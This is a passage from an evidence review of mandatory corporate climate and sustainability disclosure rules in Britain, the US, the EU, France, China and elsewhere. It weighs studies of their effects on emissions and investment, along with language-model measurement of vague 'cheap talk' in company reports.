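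### How the estimate fell from 18 to 8 per cent

Earlier versions of the study reported much larger emissions cuts. *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2019) reported a reduction of about 18 per cent over three years and called it permanent. In 2020 Downar and colleagues reported a reduction of 14 to 18 per cent and a 9 per cent rise in production costs, which higher sales almost offset. The published paper reports an 8 per cent reduction and no significant change in costs or sales.

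No version includes an estimate of how much each change in method contributed, but the comparison group is probably one of the two most important differences between the 2019 draft and the published paper. The 2019 draft included unlisted British companies, whose emissions had not been falling like those of listed British companies, and this made the listed companies' cuts look larger. Measured against unlisted British companies alone, the estimated cuts were 29 to 33 per cent. Measured against listed companies elsewhere in Europe, companies reporting for the first time cut emissions by about 16 per cent, and those that had already reported voluntarily showed no significant cut. The published paper uses only listed European companies for comparison.

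The other difference is that the draft's data ended in 2016, while the published paper's data run to 2018 and so include more of the years in which the gap closed. If the effect fades, its average over a longer period is smaller.

The published estimate also depends on how the researchers treated plants that closed. They excluded these plants, reasoning that a company is unlikely to close a plant because of a reporting rule. The estimated cut would be about 17 to 19 per cent if they attributed temporary closures to the rule, and about 24 to 26 per cent if they included permanent closures as well. They therefore regard 8 per cent as a lower bound. The 2019 draft also excluded closed plants, so this choice does not explain why the estimate fell.

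All the versions find that the rule cut emissions, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. The 2019 draft alone would suggest that the effect was more than twice as large, and permanent.

### Investors, the press and peers in Britain

*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019), a working paper last revised in 2021, estimates that the same rule cut emissions by about 16 per cent. A full draft from 2020 compares 163 British companies with 356 listed companies elsewhere in Europe from 2009 to 2016, using emissions that the companies reported themselves. It includes only companies with emissions data for 2010, so that small companies reporting for the first time would not distort the result. The British companies in the sample had therefore already been reporting voluntarily.

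Their estimate for direct (Scope 1) emissions is close to the published 8 per cent, although the two teams used different data. In the 2020 draft, total emissions fell by 14.8 per cent relative to the comparison group, but Scope 1 emissions fell by only 7.7 per cent. Scope 2 emissions fell by 18.9 per cent, and Scope 3 emissions, which the rule did not cover, did not change significantly.

The larger Scope 2 figure is harder to attribute to disclosure because the extra carbon price gave British generators a reason to burn less coal. A company that buys cleaner electricity reports lower Scope 2 emissions even if it uses as much power as before. Downar and colleagues give this as a reason for studying only Scope 1 emissions.

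Jouvenot and Krueger also looked for the source of the pressure. Before the rule, Tesco and Unilever reported their progress differently, one as an absolute reduction over several years and the other as yearly percentage changes, so investors could not tell which emitted less. Afterwards, both published comparable totals and ratios.

Institutional investors then reduced their holdings in high-emitting British companies relative to low-emitting ones, and high emitters attracted more critical press coverage. When companies published their first figures, share prices rose relative to the market for those with lower emissions than their industry peers and fell for those with higher emissions. Companies in the same industry also became more similar in their emissions. None of these changes appeared among the European comparison companies.

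The highest-emitting third of British companies cut emissions by about 19 per cent relative to high emitters elsewhere, while the lowest-emitting third made no cuts. Investor pressure and peer comparison would both produce this pattern, so it does not show which mattered more. A fall in institutional holdings also does not prove that managers cut emissions to win investors back. Jouvenot and Krueger nevertheless conclude that the motives were financial and that companies cut emissions through "costly operational adjustments". This conflicts with Downar and colleagues' published finding that costs did not rise significantly.

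Studies also disagree about companies that had already been reporting. The 2019 draft by Downar and colleagues found no significant cut in these companies' emissions when it used listed European companies for comparison. But Jody Grewal's 2021 study, which Downar and colleagues summarise, found that British companies that had reported voluntarily did cut emissions more than their counterparts abroad, especially if their emissions had been high. If Grewal is right, a company may respond to a mandate even when its figures are already public, perhaps because it can now compare itself with rivals that had not reported before.

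### Factories and benchmarking in the United States

The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires large industrial sites, typically those emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year, to report their emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), but does not limit those emissions. Sites began measuring in January 2010 and first reported in 2011. The EPA first published the figures in January 2012, so researchers can separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them.

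*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar 2023) compared American facilities with Canadian ones, which had published their emissions since 2004. After the American facilities began publishing theirs, their emissions fell by 7.9 per cent relative to Canadian emissions. The owners did not cut emissions simply by producing less or moving production abroad. Unlike the British companies, they increased their capital spending.

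Measurement without publication had no significant effect. This counts against the theory that managers will cut emissions once they know the figures, even if no one outside sees them. The test is weaker than the main one, though, because nobody had measured emissions at most of these factories before 2010. Tomar had to estimate their 2008 and 2009 emissions with a statistical model, so a small response could have gone unnoticed.

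He argues that publication worked mainly through benchmarking, in which managers compare their plant with similar ones, and offers four pieces of evidence:

- Differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20 to 31 per cent.
- Facilities that the published data showed to be more carbon-intensive than their peers later cut more. This held only for data that managers could see at the time. Newer figures that the EPA had not yet released did not predict cuts.
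- Facilities whose owners often looked up rivals' financial filings made larger cuts.
- Cuts were largest where similar facilities had started out using different industrial processes. Facilities later came to share more processes with their low-carbon peers and fewer with their high-carbon ones.

The result on unreleased data is the most persuasive. If dirty plants were improving anyway, the newest, unreleased figures should have predicted the cuts at least as well as the published ones.

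Benchmarking explains how managers can find savings, but not why they would look for them. Tomar found larger emissions cuts in states whose senators favoured climate action, and at facilities tied to their members of Congress through campaign donations. He infers that companies feared future legislation. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public, perhaps because the figures were published plant by plant on a government website rather than in annual reports.

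The American data are less reliable than the verified European figures. Companies certify their own reports, although the EPA runs automatic checks and can question anything unusual. The law allows penalties of up to $37,500 a day, but the EPA had taken no enforcement action under the programme by the time of the study.

### Power plants that did not have to report

The American government had already collected power plants' emissions data for years when the reporting programme made those data easier to find and compare. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared coal, oil and gas plants that had to report with those below the reporting threshold, using their carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour from 2004 to 2018.

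Emission rates at reporting plants fell by about 7 per cent relative to the others. The estimated cut was 10 per cent for plants with publicly traded owners and 11 per cent for those whose owners belonged to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Larger cuts at these plants would be expected if investor pressure played a part, whereas Tomar found no such evidence among the factories he studied.

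But some companies owned both plants that had to report and plants that were exempt. These companies cut emission rates at their reporting plants, while rates at their exempt plants rose by 25 to 56 per cent. Yang and colleagues read this as strategic behaviour by companies that find disclosure costly.

The rise at exempt plants matters less in tonnes than the percentages suggest, because those plants are small. If a plant emitting a million tonnes a year becomes 7 per cent cleaner, it emits 70,000 tonnes less at the same output. An exempt plant emitting 15,000 tonnes that becomes 50 per cent dirtier adds only 7,500. The larger problem is that the 7 per cent figure comes from comparing reporting plants with exempt ones. If the rule made some exempt plants dirtier, that widened the gap between the two groups, and the figure overstates the cuts at reporting plants.

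Cheap shale gas is another possible explanation. It led large American utilities to switch from coal during the same years, and small plants may have been less able to switch.

Two further findings are less encouraging about disclosure. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same programme at the level of whole companies and found that those it covered improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than others did, but did not cut their absolute emissions significantly more. A company can emit less for each dollar of sales and still emit as much in total if its sales grow. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that, under electricity disclosure laws that predate the federal programme, cleaner companies became cleaner still and dirtier ones changed little. That is the reverse of the catching-up seen in Britain and among Tomar's factories.

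### Mine-safety records in annual reports

Evidence from mine safety suggests that publishing figures more prominently can by itself change companies' conduct. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, required mining companies that file with the SEC to include their mines' accidents and safety violations in their financial reports. These records were already public because companies had to report them to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017), whose work Downar and colleagues summarise, found that worker safety improved at the affected companies' mines.

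Tomar considers this result consistent with closer scrutiny by investors. In a summary of his research, he writes that the SEC's then-proposed climate rule might therefore cut emissions through a different mechanism from the one he found in factories. Investors routinely read annual reports, but few would search a safety regulator's database for each mine a company owns.

The parallel with climate is imperfect. A mine accident harms identifiable people in one place, so local newspapers and analysts have an obvious reason to care about it, whereas the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide is spread across the world.

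### Emissions that moved to suppliers abroad

A cement maker can reduce its Scope 1 emissions by closing a kiln and buying the same material from a supplier. The emissions then count as Scope 3 emissions, which the British rule did not require it to report. During the government's consultation, supporters of Scope 3 reporting argued that it would stop companies from cutting their reported emissions through outsourcing. The government left Scope 3 out of the rule because of the cost to business.

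Deng, Hung and Wang (2024), in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, tested whether companies outsourced emissions. They compared 321 British companies with 522 others listed in Europe between 2008 and 2018. The British companies' Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell relative to the others', but their estimated Scope 3 emissions from suppliers rose by 4.3 per cent. Total emissions changed little.

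Few companies measured Scope 3 emissions at the time, and fewer than 6 per cent of the sample published them, so the study relies on estimates by Trucost, a commercial data provider. Other researchers have found that such estimates mostly track a company's size, growth and industry. The British companies' sales and purchasing costs also rose relative to the comparison group. The study adjusts for company size and sales growth, but part of the estimated rise in Scope 3 emissions may still reflect companies buying more rather than moving production to suppliers.

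The size of the changes also makes it unlikely that outsourced Scope 1 emissions alone account for the rise in supplier emissions, unless suppliers emitted far more than the companies had for the same work. A typical British company in the sample emitted about 24,000 tonnes directly and about 157,000 through its suppliers. An 8 per cent cut in direct emissions would save roughly 1,900 tonnes, while a 4.3 per cent rise in supplier emissions would add about 6,800.

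A separate calculation in the paper points to a smaller shift. Before the rule, when a British company cut 100 tonnes of Scope 1 emissions, its Scope 3 emissions typically also fell by 73 tonnes, since both depend on how much it produces. After the rule, the same cut came with a fall of only 56 tonnes. By that measure, about 17 of every 100 tonnes cut moved to suppliers.

Deng and colleagues have better evidence from the suppliers, whose direct emissions figures depend less on Trucost's estimates. Emissions rose at the British companies' foreign suppliers but not at those of the comparison companies. Emissions fell at suppliers within the UK, which were also subject to the rule. The increase abroad was greater at suppliers with long-standing ties to their British customers and in industries with few other buyers, where a supplier is less able to refuse the work. The data don't include private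 suppliers, so the analysis could miss outsourcing to them.

Other studies do not find this displacement. Jouvenot and Krueger saw no significant change in Scope 3 emissions, though they relied on the few companies that published them. The cross-country study *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* (Tan, Luo and Su, presented in 2026) found that mandates reduced Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions. Mandates differ between countries, and one that covers Scope 3 removes much of the incentive to outsource emissions. Deng and colleagues themselves cite research in which suppliers cut their emissions after a major customer began to publish its Scope 3 figures.

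The supplier evidence makes some displacement after the British rule likely, but not the complete offset that the total-emissions result implies. Economists have begun to model this problem. For instance, *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) models companies that can outsource to suppliers while disclosure rules differ between jurisdictions.

### Relative cuts, emissions caps and the role of figures

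British companies' emissions fell both in absolute terms and relative to those of other companies. In the raw figures from Jouvenot and Krueger, average emissions fell by about 14 per cent at British companies and about 4 per cent at the others. These figures include Scope 2 emissions, so they also reflect the effect of cleaner electricity.

Even a lasting, absolute cut at one company may not reduce Europe's total emissions. The plants that Downar and colleagues studied operate under an EU-wide cap. When a British steelmaker emits a tonne less, it needs one fewer allowance, and another company can buy that allowance and emit the tonne instead. Unless the EU cancels the spare allowances, disclosure mainly shifts emissions between companies rather than reducing the total. American factories mostly faced no such cap, so their cuts are more likely to have reduced total emissions.

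Self-reported data are also hard to interpret because a new rule may change how companies calculate emissions as well as how much they emit. A company that switches to a more favourable method in the year the rule starts will appear to have cut its emissions. Verified plant data largely avoid this problem, which is a good reason to give the 8 per cent estimate for Scope 1 more weight than the larger estimates.

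The American programme also helps to separate the effect of figures from that of narrative, because it required emissions data and technical details about each site but no account of strategy or board oversight. The estimated cut at factories was still almost the same as the British one. The two estimates come from different countries and industries, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that comparable figures can change conduct without a narrative. Evidence on the effect of narrative alone has to come from studies of broader reporting mandates, which rely much more on description.

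## Natural experiments on broader sustainability and climate-risk reports

Some mandates require companies to describe their policies, their risks and what they are doing about them. These mandates resemble AI framework laws more closely than emissions rules do. Researchers have studied three in particular: the EU's NFRD, a French law on investors and a Chinese rule on annual reports. The main study of each found that companies or investors changed their conduct relative to others. These results are less certain than those for emissions rules, and very little research tests the later TCFD-style mandates.

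### Corporate responsibility under the NFRD

The NFRD, which first applied to reports on the financial year 2017, let large companies choose their own indicators. In *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022) found that companies within the directive's scope increased their corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities, a broad term for environmental and social efforts, and began doing so before the directive took effect.

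The early start is plausible because a company that will have to describe its human-rights policy in 2018 has a reason to adopt one in 2016. But it also makes the effect of the directive harder to separate from other pressures on European companies in those years, such as the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Fiechter and colleagues ran tests whose results made a general European trend a less likely explanation.

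The increase was concentrated in companies that had previously reported and done little. Peer comparison would produce this pattern, since companies that lag behind their peers would look worst in it.

The main weakness is how activity is measured. Ernst notes in *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* that studies of the directive, including this one, have mostly relied on companies' reporting practices or on ratings by outside agencies, which take much of their information from what companies publish. Suppose a chemical company has recycled its water for ten years without mentioning it. Its first report under the directive describes the programme and its rating rises, although nothing at the plant has changed. The problem is worst for companies that had reported little, the group in which Fiechter and colleagues found the effect.

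They tried to rule this out by looking at other outcomes, including new CSR initiatives, better internal management of CSR, and company performance. They concluded that the improvements went beyond greenwashing. These checks help, but outsiders usually learn about a new initiative or policy from the company itself, and a new policy may not change daily work. Baradulinaitė (2023), in *Does a widespread CSR reporting mandate provide sustained real effects?*, followed the directive's effects to 2021 and found that disclosure increased lastingly, but the results for CSR activity were inconclusive. It is a master's thesis and deserves little weight, but its results are what one would expect if the ratings had partly captured better reporting.

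### Emissions under the NFRD

Ernst tested whether the directive changed companies' greenhouse gas emissions, water use and waste. The study compares European companies above the directive's size thresholds with American companies that operate only in the United States, using data from 2010 to 2021. It uses 2016 as the directive's start date, when member states began to write it into national law.

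The European companies' total emissions, including those of their suppliers, fell by 14 to 22 per cent relative to the American companies', depending on the statistical method. The low end should probably be about 17 per cent, because the 14 per cent figure matches the paper's estimate for direct (Scope 1) emissions alone. The gap widened over time.

The clearest cuts came in finance and health care, which emit relatively little. The average financial company in the data emitted about 0.36 million tonnes a year, compared with 13.6 million for the average energy company. Ernst estimates that financial companies cut their emissions by about 22 per cent, which would save about 78,000 tonnes a year at the average one. A 1 per cent cut at the average energy company would save more.

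In energy, materials and utilities, the sectors with the highest emissions, Ernst estimated that the directive cut total emissions by roughly 8 to 14 per cent, but the estimates were not statistically significant. The directive may have reduced emissions in these sectors, but the study does not establish that it did.

Several of Ernst's other results raise doubts about the American comparison group. Japanese and Swiss companies, which the study used as a check because the directive didn't cover them, also improved significantly after 2016. Ernst discounts this result because their performance was already on a different path before 2016. Even so, large companies in many countries may have been improving faster than purely domestic American ones.

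American companies with at least one subsidiary in the EU also cut their total emissions by about 19 per cent relative to purely domestic companies. Ernst attributes this to the "Brussels effect", the influence of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. But these companies cut emissions by nearly as much as European companies did, despite being much less exposed to the directive. A simpler explanation is that large multinationals were cutting emissions anyway.

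The emissions data come from Trucost and, like the British supplier figures, are partly estimates. Ernst adjusts for whether a figure was reported or estimated, but estimates are weak evidence of changes inside a company's plants.

### France's Article 173 and fossil-fuel investments

From January 2016, Article 173 of France's 2015 energy transition law required investors (insurers, pension funds and asset managers) to explain how climate change and climate policy could cause them losses, and whether their portfolios were consistent with limiting warming to 2°C. Besides these narrative explanations, they had to report the carbon footprint of their investments. They could choose their own methods and could omit an item if they explained why.

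Mésonnier and Nguyen (2021), in *Showing off cleaner hands*, examined how the law affected investors' holdings of fossil-fuel companies' shares and bonds. They used records that the euro area's central banks collect on who holds each security, so the outcome does not depend on what investors wrote in their climate reports. This is a major advantage over studies based on ratings.

The law did not cover banks, and no other euro-area country had a similar law at the time. Mésonnier and Nguyen could therefore make two comparisons at once, a method called triple difference. The invented figures below show the change in fossil-fuel holdings, in percentage points, after the law began.

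| | Insurers, pension funds and asset managers | Banks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | −25 | +5 | −30 |
| Rest of the euro area | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Estimated effect | | | −40 |

The comparison with French banks removes the effect of events that changed all French financial institutions' holdings equally. The comparison with other countries removes the effect of events that changed funds' and insurers' holdings differently from banks' holdings throughout the euro area.

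French institutional investors held an estimated 39 per cent less in fossil-fuel securities than they would have without the law. They had held about €71 billion at the end of 2015, so the reduction was worth about €28 billion. The effect built up during 2016 and then stayed roughly constant until the data ended in 2019. It remained when Mésonnier and Nguyen removed the effect of changes in market prices and when they left out each of the largest comparison countries in turn.

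Investors cut their holdings in coal and unconventional fuels, such as oil sands and shale gas, about twice as much as those in conventional oil and gas. They also cut holdings in companies outside the euro area 3.5 times as much as holdings in companies inside it. Financial risk alone does not easily explain the second difference, since European oil companies also face strict climate policies, so investors may have sold the holdings that were easiest to give up.

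The study's main limitation is that only one country had the law. If something else put pressure on French funds and insurers but not on French banks, the 39 per cent would include its effect. For example, clients might have asked for greener funds after Paris hosted the climate conference in December 2015.

Compliance was also weak. Mésonnier and Nguyen cite an official French review that found only half of the 48 largest institutions had published at least some information on every required subject. Hilke, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Taking climate-related disclosure to the next level*, described the first three years' results as mixed. Investors may have sold fossil-fuel securities because they expected scrutiny, even if their reports were poor. But many institutions only partly followed the rule, so such a large effect is also a reason to suspect other causes.

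Selling a share does not reduce emissions, because somebody else buys it. Euro-area financial institutions as a whole increased their fossil-fuel holdings from €377 billion at the end of 2013 to €488 billion in September 2019. The French law seems to have changed what investors did, but the study does not show that any oil or coal company produced less as a result.

### China's environmental section in annual reports

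In June 2021 China's securities regulator required listed companies to include an environmental and social section in their annual reports, and encouraged them to describe there what they had done to reduce carbon emissions and the results. The rule did not require an emissions figure, so it was closer to a purely narrative mandate than either the NFRD or Article 173. Companies could mark the carbon item "not applicable", and 58 per cent did so in the first year.

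*Navigating Emission Reduction* (Huang, Lu and Zhang, 2024), a preliminary draft, compared companies that described their carbon measures with companies that marked the item "not applicable". It matched the two groups on 2018 emissions, which left 492 companies. In 2021, emissions per yuan of sales fell 7.5 per cent at the disclosing companies relative to the others. Absolute emissions rose in both groups as the economy grew, but less at the disclosing companies.

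The effect depended on where a company had its headquarters. Huang and colleagues looked at two kinds of regional support. One was government-authorised agencies that verify emissions, which indicate how many carbon specialists work in the region. The other was central-bank funding that helps banks make low-interest loans for green projects. Companies in regions with such support reduced their carbon intensity, but the rule had no significant effect on companies in regions without it.

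A company that has to describe its carbon measures still needs money for new equipment and engineers who can find savings. Rewards paid after a project was finished made no significant difference overall, but they helped companies with experience of carbon trading, perhaps because those companies already knew what to do.

Political pressure may explain part of the response. China had announced in 2020 that its emissions would peak by 2030, and local officials are judged partly on regional carbon targets. In a survey by Huang and colleagues, 45 per cent of disclosing companies said they had increased their efforts to cut emissions because of the rule. Nearly all of these said the rule matched the direction of national policy, and 71 per cent mentioned greater attention from investors, regulators and others. Companies had a duty to describe their measures, and may have taken this as an instruction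 to cut emissions. A similar rule might achieve less where the government has less influence over companies.

The comparison is also questionable. Cheng (2024), in *Discussion of "Navigating emission reduction"*, points out that the rule applied to every listed company with substantial emissions, so a company with emissions similar to a disclosing company's should have disclosed too. Of the non-disclosing companies surveyed, only 52 per cent said their emissions were low, while 31 per cent said the requirement was unclear.

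Disclosure was therefore partly a choice, and companies that were already cutting emissions had more to write about. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate the effect. Their data also cover only one year under the rule, which began halfway through that year, and many of the emissions figures are estimates. Cheng adds that regions with more verification agencies may simply have enforced the rule more strictly.

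An earlier Chinese mandate for general CSR reports provides evidence from outside company reports. Chen and colleagues (2018), whose work Huang and colleagues summarise, found that wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities most affected by that mandate. Unlike a company's rating, a city's pollution does not improve just because companies write better reports.

### Few tests of TCFD and CSRD reporting

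Studies that isolate the effect of a TCFD-style mandate on emissions, investment or governance are hard to find, as are studies of the first reports under the CSRD. This gap limits every inference from climate disclosure to AI frameworks, because TCFD reports are the climate documents most like those frameworks.

*Mandatory TCFD Disclosure and Corporate Financial Performance* (2025) uses difference-in-differences to estimate the British mandate's effect on the profitability of non-financial companies, but a company can become more profitable without managing its climate risks any better.

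Witney (2026) reviewed the British evidence in *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* and found that most of it comes from the 2013 emissions rule. That rule did not require companies to explain how climate change would affect their business or how they planned to adapt, so it provides little evidence on whether such explanations change conduct. Witney concludes that nobody yet knows whether the newer mandates will have an effect similar to the 2013 rule's.

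Some studies in Witney's review concern governance. After 2013, British listed companies appear to have put more directors on board committees dealing with the environment, although a larger committee does not necessarily change any decisions. Baboukardos and colleagues (2024) found that companies with stronger internal climate policies cut emissions more after the rule. Those policies may have helped reduce emissions, or companies that already intended to cut emissions may have been more likely to write them.

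New Zealand's mandate covers about 200 large companies and financial institutions, which began filing reports in 2024. One of its official goals is to make climate change a routine consideration in business, investment, lending and insurance decisions, according to the business ministry's web page *Mandatory climate-related disclosures*. In *To Disclose, or Not to Disclose*, which they describe as the first empirical evaluation of a comprehensive climate disclosure mandate, Gehricke, Leippold and colleagues (2025) found that companies reported significantly more, though more reporting is not in itself a real effect.

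Walton, Gehricke and Hazelhurst (2024) interviewed 20 New Zealand organisations about the same mandate. Some saw the reports as a compliance exercise, while others saw strategic value in them. The interviews help explain how managers approached the work, but they cannot show what the organisations would have done without the mandate.

A study co-authored by Charl de Villiers, an accounting professor, reached a less favourable finding. The University of Auckland's *When climate reporting fails to create impact* (2024) summarises the study as concluding that disclosure "doesn't guarantee better behaviour". The university published this summary just after companies had filed their first reports under New Zealand's mandate, which was too early to judge that mandate.

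Japan's climate reporting was voluntary for years, but the Financial Services Agency (2026), the country's financial regulator, now describes sustainability disclosure as mandatory for listed companies and still in need of better comparability. The amended reporting rules applied to financial years ending on or after 31 March 2023, according to JPX, which runs the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A study that uses Japanese companies as a voluntary comparison group after that date will probably misjudge the effect of a mandate elsewhere.

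The CSRD is too recent to have produced much evidence. The first companies reported under it in 2025, for the 2024 financial year. Researchers could look for earlier effects from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the directive, but they would have to separate the effects of companies' preparations from those of a rising carbon price and the 2022 energy crisis.

### Broad reports and emissions figures compared

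The estimated effects of broad reports are often larger than those of emissions figures, but the evidence for them is weaker. Most studies of emissions figures found cuts of 7 to 16 per cent. The Chinese estimate for broad reports is similar, at 7.5 per cent, while the NFRD estimate is roughly two to three times the British 8 per cent. The American comparison group probably accounts for part of that difference, since a directive that prescribed no indicators seems unlikely to cut emissions so much more than a rule requiring companies to publish their emissions. France's 39 per cent measures investments and is not comparable with either. The main studies of broad reports found that conduct improved on average, but found no clear effect in Europe's most polluting sectors or in Chinese regions without support. In Britain, by contrast, the highest emitters made the largest cuts. Among the studies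 of broad reports, only the French one measures its main outcome about as reliably as the British study of verified emissions, and the French law required a carbon footprint as well as a narrative. There is therefore some evidence that broad reporting mandates change conduct, but very little that narrative disclosure alone does.

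## Comparisons of what companies said with what they did

Researchers who suspect greenwashing compare companies' reports with their emissions, loans or results. They have found that large companies' climate commitments became vaguer between 2010 and 2020, and that the euro-area banks that wrote most about sustainable lending lent slightly more to polluting industries than other banks did. Nearly a third of companies with emissions targets for 2020 published no outcome that researchers could find. Reports can thus give a misleading picture of what companies do. But unlike the natural experiments, most of these studies have no comparison group of companies outside a reporting rule, so they cannot show what the companies would have done if they had published nothing.

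### How a language model measures vague commitments

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Annual reports are too long and too numerous to check by hand, so researchers use language models to find such statements. Several studies use ClimateBERT, a model trained on more than two million paragraphs about climate, according to *ClimateBert* (2021). Researchers then train it on passages that people have labelled so that it can sort new ones.

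The Dutch bank ING wrote in its 2020 annual report that it had cut its "direct exposure to coal-fired power plants by 43 percent" and was committed to bringing it close to zero by the end of 2025. *“Glossy Green” Banks* (Giannetti, Jasova and colleagues, 2024), a study of euro-area banks, quotes this passage. The table compares it with an invented one: "We are committed to helping our clients build a low-carbon future."

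| Question for the classifier | ING's passage | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about climate? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it state a commitment or an action? | Yes, a cut already made and another promised | Yes, a promise to help clients |
| Is it specific? | Yes, it gives a type of loan, a percentage and a date | No, it gives no quantity, date or particular action |
| Does it count as cheap talk? | No | Yes |

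The cheap-talk index is the share of a report's commitments that are non-specific. A bank that makes 20 commitments, 12 of them like the invented passage, scores 0.6.

The score depends partly on how much text the model classifies at once. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026) classify single sentences in the sustainability reports of the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large euro-area companies. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) classifies paragraphs, then uses thresholds to label each report specific or general. A five-sentence passage with one figure might count as one specific paragraph, or as one specific sentence and four vague ones.

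The model also cannot verify statements. It would rate ING's passage as specific even if the 43 per cent figure were false, or if ING had lent more to oil refiners in the meantime. A company can lower its score with precise but trivial promises, such as replacing 400 office lights by June. The index therefore detects empty statements, but researchers need separate data on conduct to find false or selective ones.

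### What companies added after endorsing the TCFD

*Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, by Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke, used ClimateBERT to test whether companies that publicly endorsed the TCFD then reported more about climate risk. The study covered six years of annual reports from more than 800 supporters, using reports from before the recommendations came out in 2017 as a baseline.

By 2020 the amount of TCFD-style information had grown by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase came under governance and risk management, where companies describe their processes. Outside energy and utilities, reports still contained little about strategy or about metrics and targets, the two pillars that investors most need to judge how much a company could lose. Bingler and colleagues concluded that the TCFD's supporters had picked the least revealing disclosures and might simply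 have rearranged existing information under its headings.

The TCFD's reviewers had estimated an increase of 6 points, but they recorded only whether a company made each disclosure. A single sentence can change the recorded answer from "no" to "yes" while adding almost nothing to a 200-page report.

Marzie Hejrani, at the University of Auckland, used difference-in-differences to compare American companies that endorsed the TCFD with those that did not, over 12 years. Bingler and colleagues did not make this comparison. Hejrani found that after 2017 supporters disclosed significantly more than other companies on governance, strategy and risk management, but not on metrics. The two studies' findings differ on strategy, but both found little improvement on metrics, the pillar that covers figures.

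French companies were an exception in the study by Bingler and colleagues. By 2020 they disclosed much more than the full sample, particularly on strategy and metrics, which the researchers attribute to Article 173. A mandate may therefore reduce selective reporting, but this evidence comes from one country, and the law applied to investors rather than to all companies. In *Disclosure Dynamism*, González Cortés, Lodh and colleagues (2025) found that Britain's largest listed companies made more and more climate claims from 2016 to 2023, a period that includes the start of mandatory TCFD reporting. They counted claims, so the increase could reflect more climate action or only more writing about it.

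### Vague commitments, emissions and climate initiatives

*How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) applied the cheap-talk index to 14,584 annual reports from about 1,500 companies in the MSCI World share index, covering 2010 to 2020. Climate commitments increased by nearly 20 per cent over the decade, while vague commitments increased by almost 80 per cent relative to specific ones. Financial institutions made over 150 per cent more commitments, and their cheap talk rose by more than 60 per cent.

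The link between vague commitments and emissions growth is weaker than the study's summary suggests. Bingler and colleagues report in their presentation that "cheap talkers" increase their emissions more, but their tables show no significant relationship over the whole decade. From 2017 to 2020, total emissions, including Scope 3, grew faster at companies with vaguer commitments. For Scopes 1 and 2 alone, the relationship was significant in only one of two versions of the calculation.

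The clearest result therefore depends on Scope 3 figures, which are often estimates that can rise just because a company's sales rise. The calculation for total emissions explained only about 7 per cent of the differences in emissions growth, even after accounting for each company's country and sector.

Companies with more critical press coverage of environmental incidents made vaguer commitments in the same year, possibly to repair their reputations. Companies with vaguer commitments also received more critical coverage the following year, though this pattern was clear only from 2017.

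Bingler and colleagues also compared three climate initiatives that put different kinds of pressure on companies. A company could endorse the TCFD without anyone checking its reports. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) approves companies' emissions targets. In Climate Action 100+, investors choose large emitters and press them to change.

| Initiative | Difference in the cheap-talk index, 2010–2020 |
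|---|---|
| TCFD supporters | 3 to 4 percentage points higher |
| Companies with science-based targets | No significant difference |
| Companies that Climate Action 100+ investors engaged | 4 to 6 percentage points lower |

Bingler and colleagues' blog post about the study presents TCFD support as a cause of more cheap talk, which overstates the evidence. From 2017, once the recommendations existed, the difference shrank to between 2 and 3 points and was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. Endorsing the TCFD did not make companies' commitments more specific, but it may not have made them vaguer.

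The Climate Action 100+ result held in both periods. It fits the idea that companies write more precisely when a reader with power over them asks questions. But the investors chose which companies to press, and large emitters may already have had more concrete plans to describe.

### Green reports and lending to polluters

Outsiders cannot see most of a bank's loans, so they are unlikely to catch a misleading report. Giannetti and colleagues had access to confidential central-bank records of company loans above €25,000. They compared new loans from 2014 to 2020 with nearly 1,400 reports and other documents from 101 large euro-area banking groups.

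The researchers asked GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, whether each paragraph showed that the bank's lending policies were environmentally sustainable. The paragraphs that got a "yes" made up about 4.5 per cent of the banks' text on average. Each year, the researchers classed the fifth of banks with the highest share as high reporters. They classed an industry as polluting if it was in the top fifth for emissions relative to the value it produced, which included oil refining, electricity and air travel.

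High reporters lent 3.3 per cent more than other banks to companies in polluting industries, but no more to companies in the cleanest industries. The difference is small, but it is the opposite of what a reader of the reports would expect. The difference was larger for small borrowers, whose loans are the hardest for outsiders to see.

Giannetti and colleagues found no sign that such loans funded cleaner equipment, which is how a bank could defend them. Polluting companies that borrowed from high reporters did not reduce their emissions intensity over the next three years, and they did not invest more than other companies in their industries. High reporters were especially likely to lend to polluters that were already heavily in debt. According to the researchers' post on the European Central Bank's blog, *Green lending* (2023), banks may renew such loans to avoid recording losses.

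Mandatory reporting under the NFRD did not prevent the mismatch between what banks said and what they did, because a bank could describe its shrinking coal portfolio in detail and leave out the rest of its lending.

In *Do banks practice what they preach?* (2023), Gambacorta, Polizzi and colleagues used the same loan records and reached a partly different result. They counted 109 environmental terms in the reports of 52 banks and compared the totals with the banks' outstanding loans in 2019. Banks that used more of these terms lent less to high-emitting companies, but those whose reports had a positive tone lent more to them.

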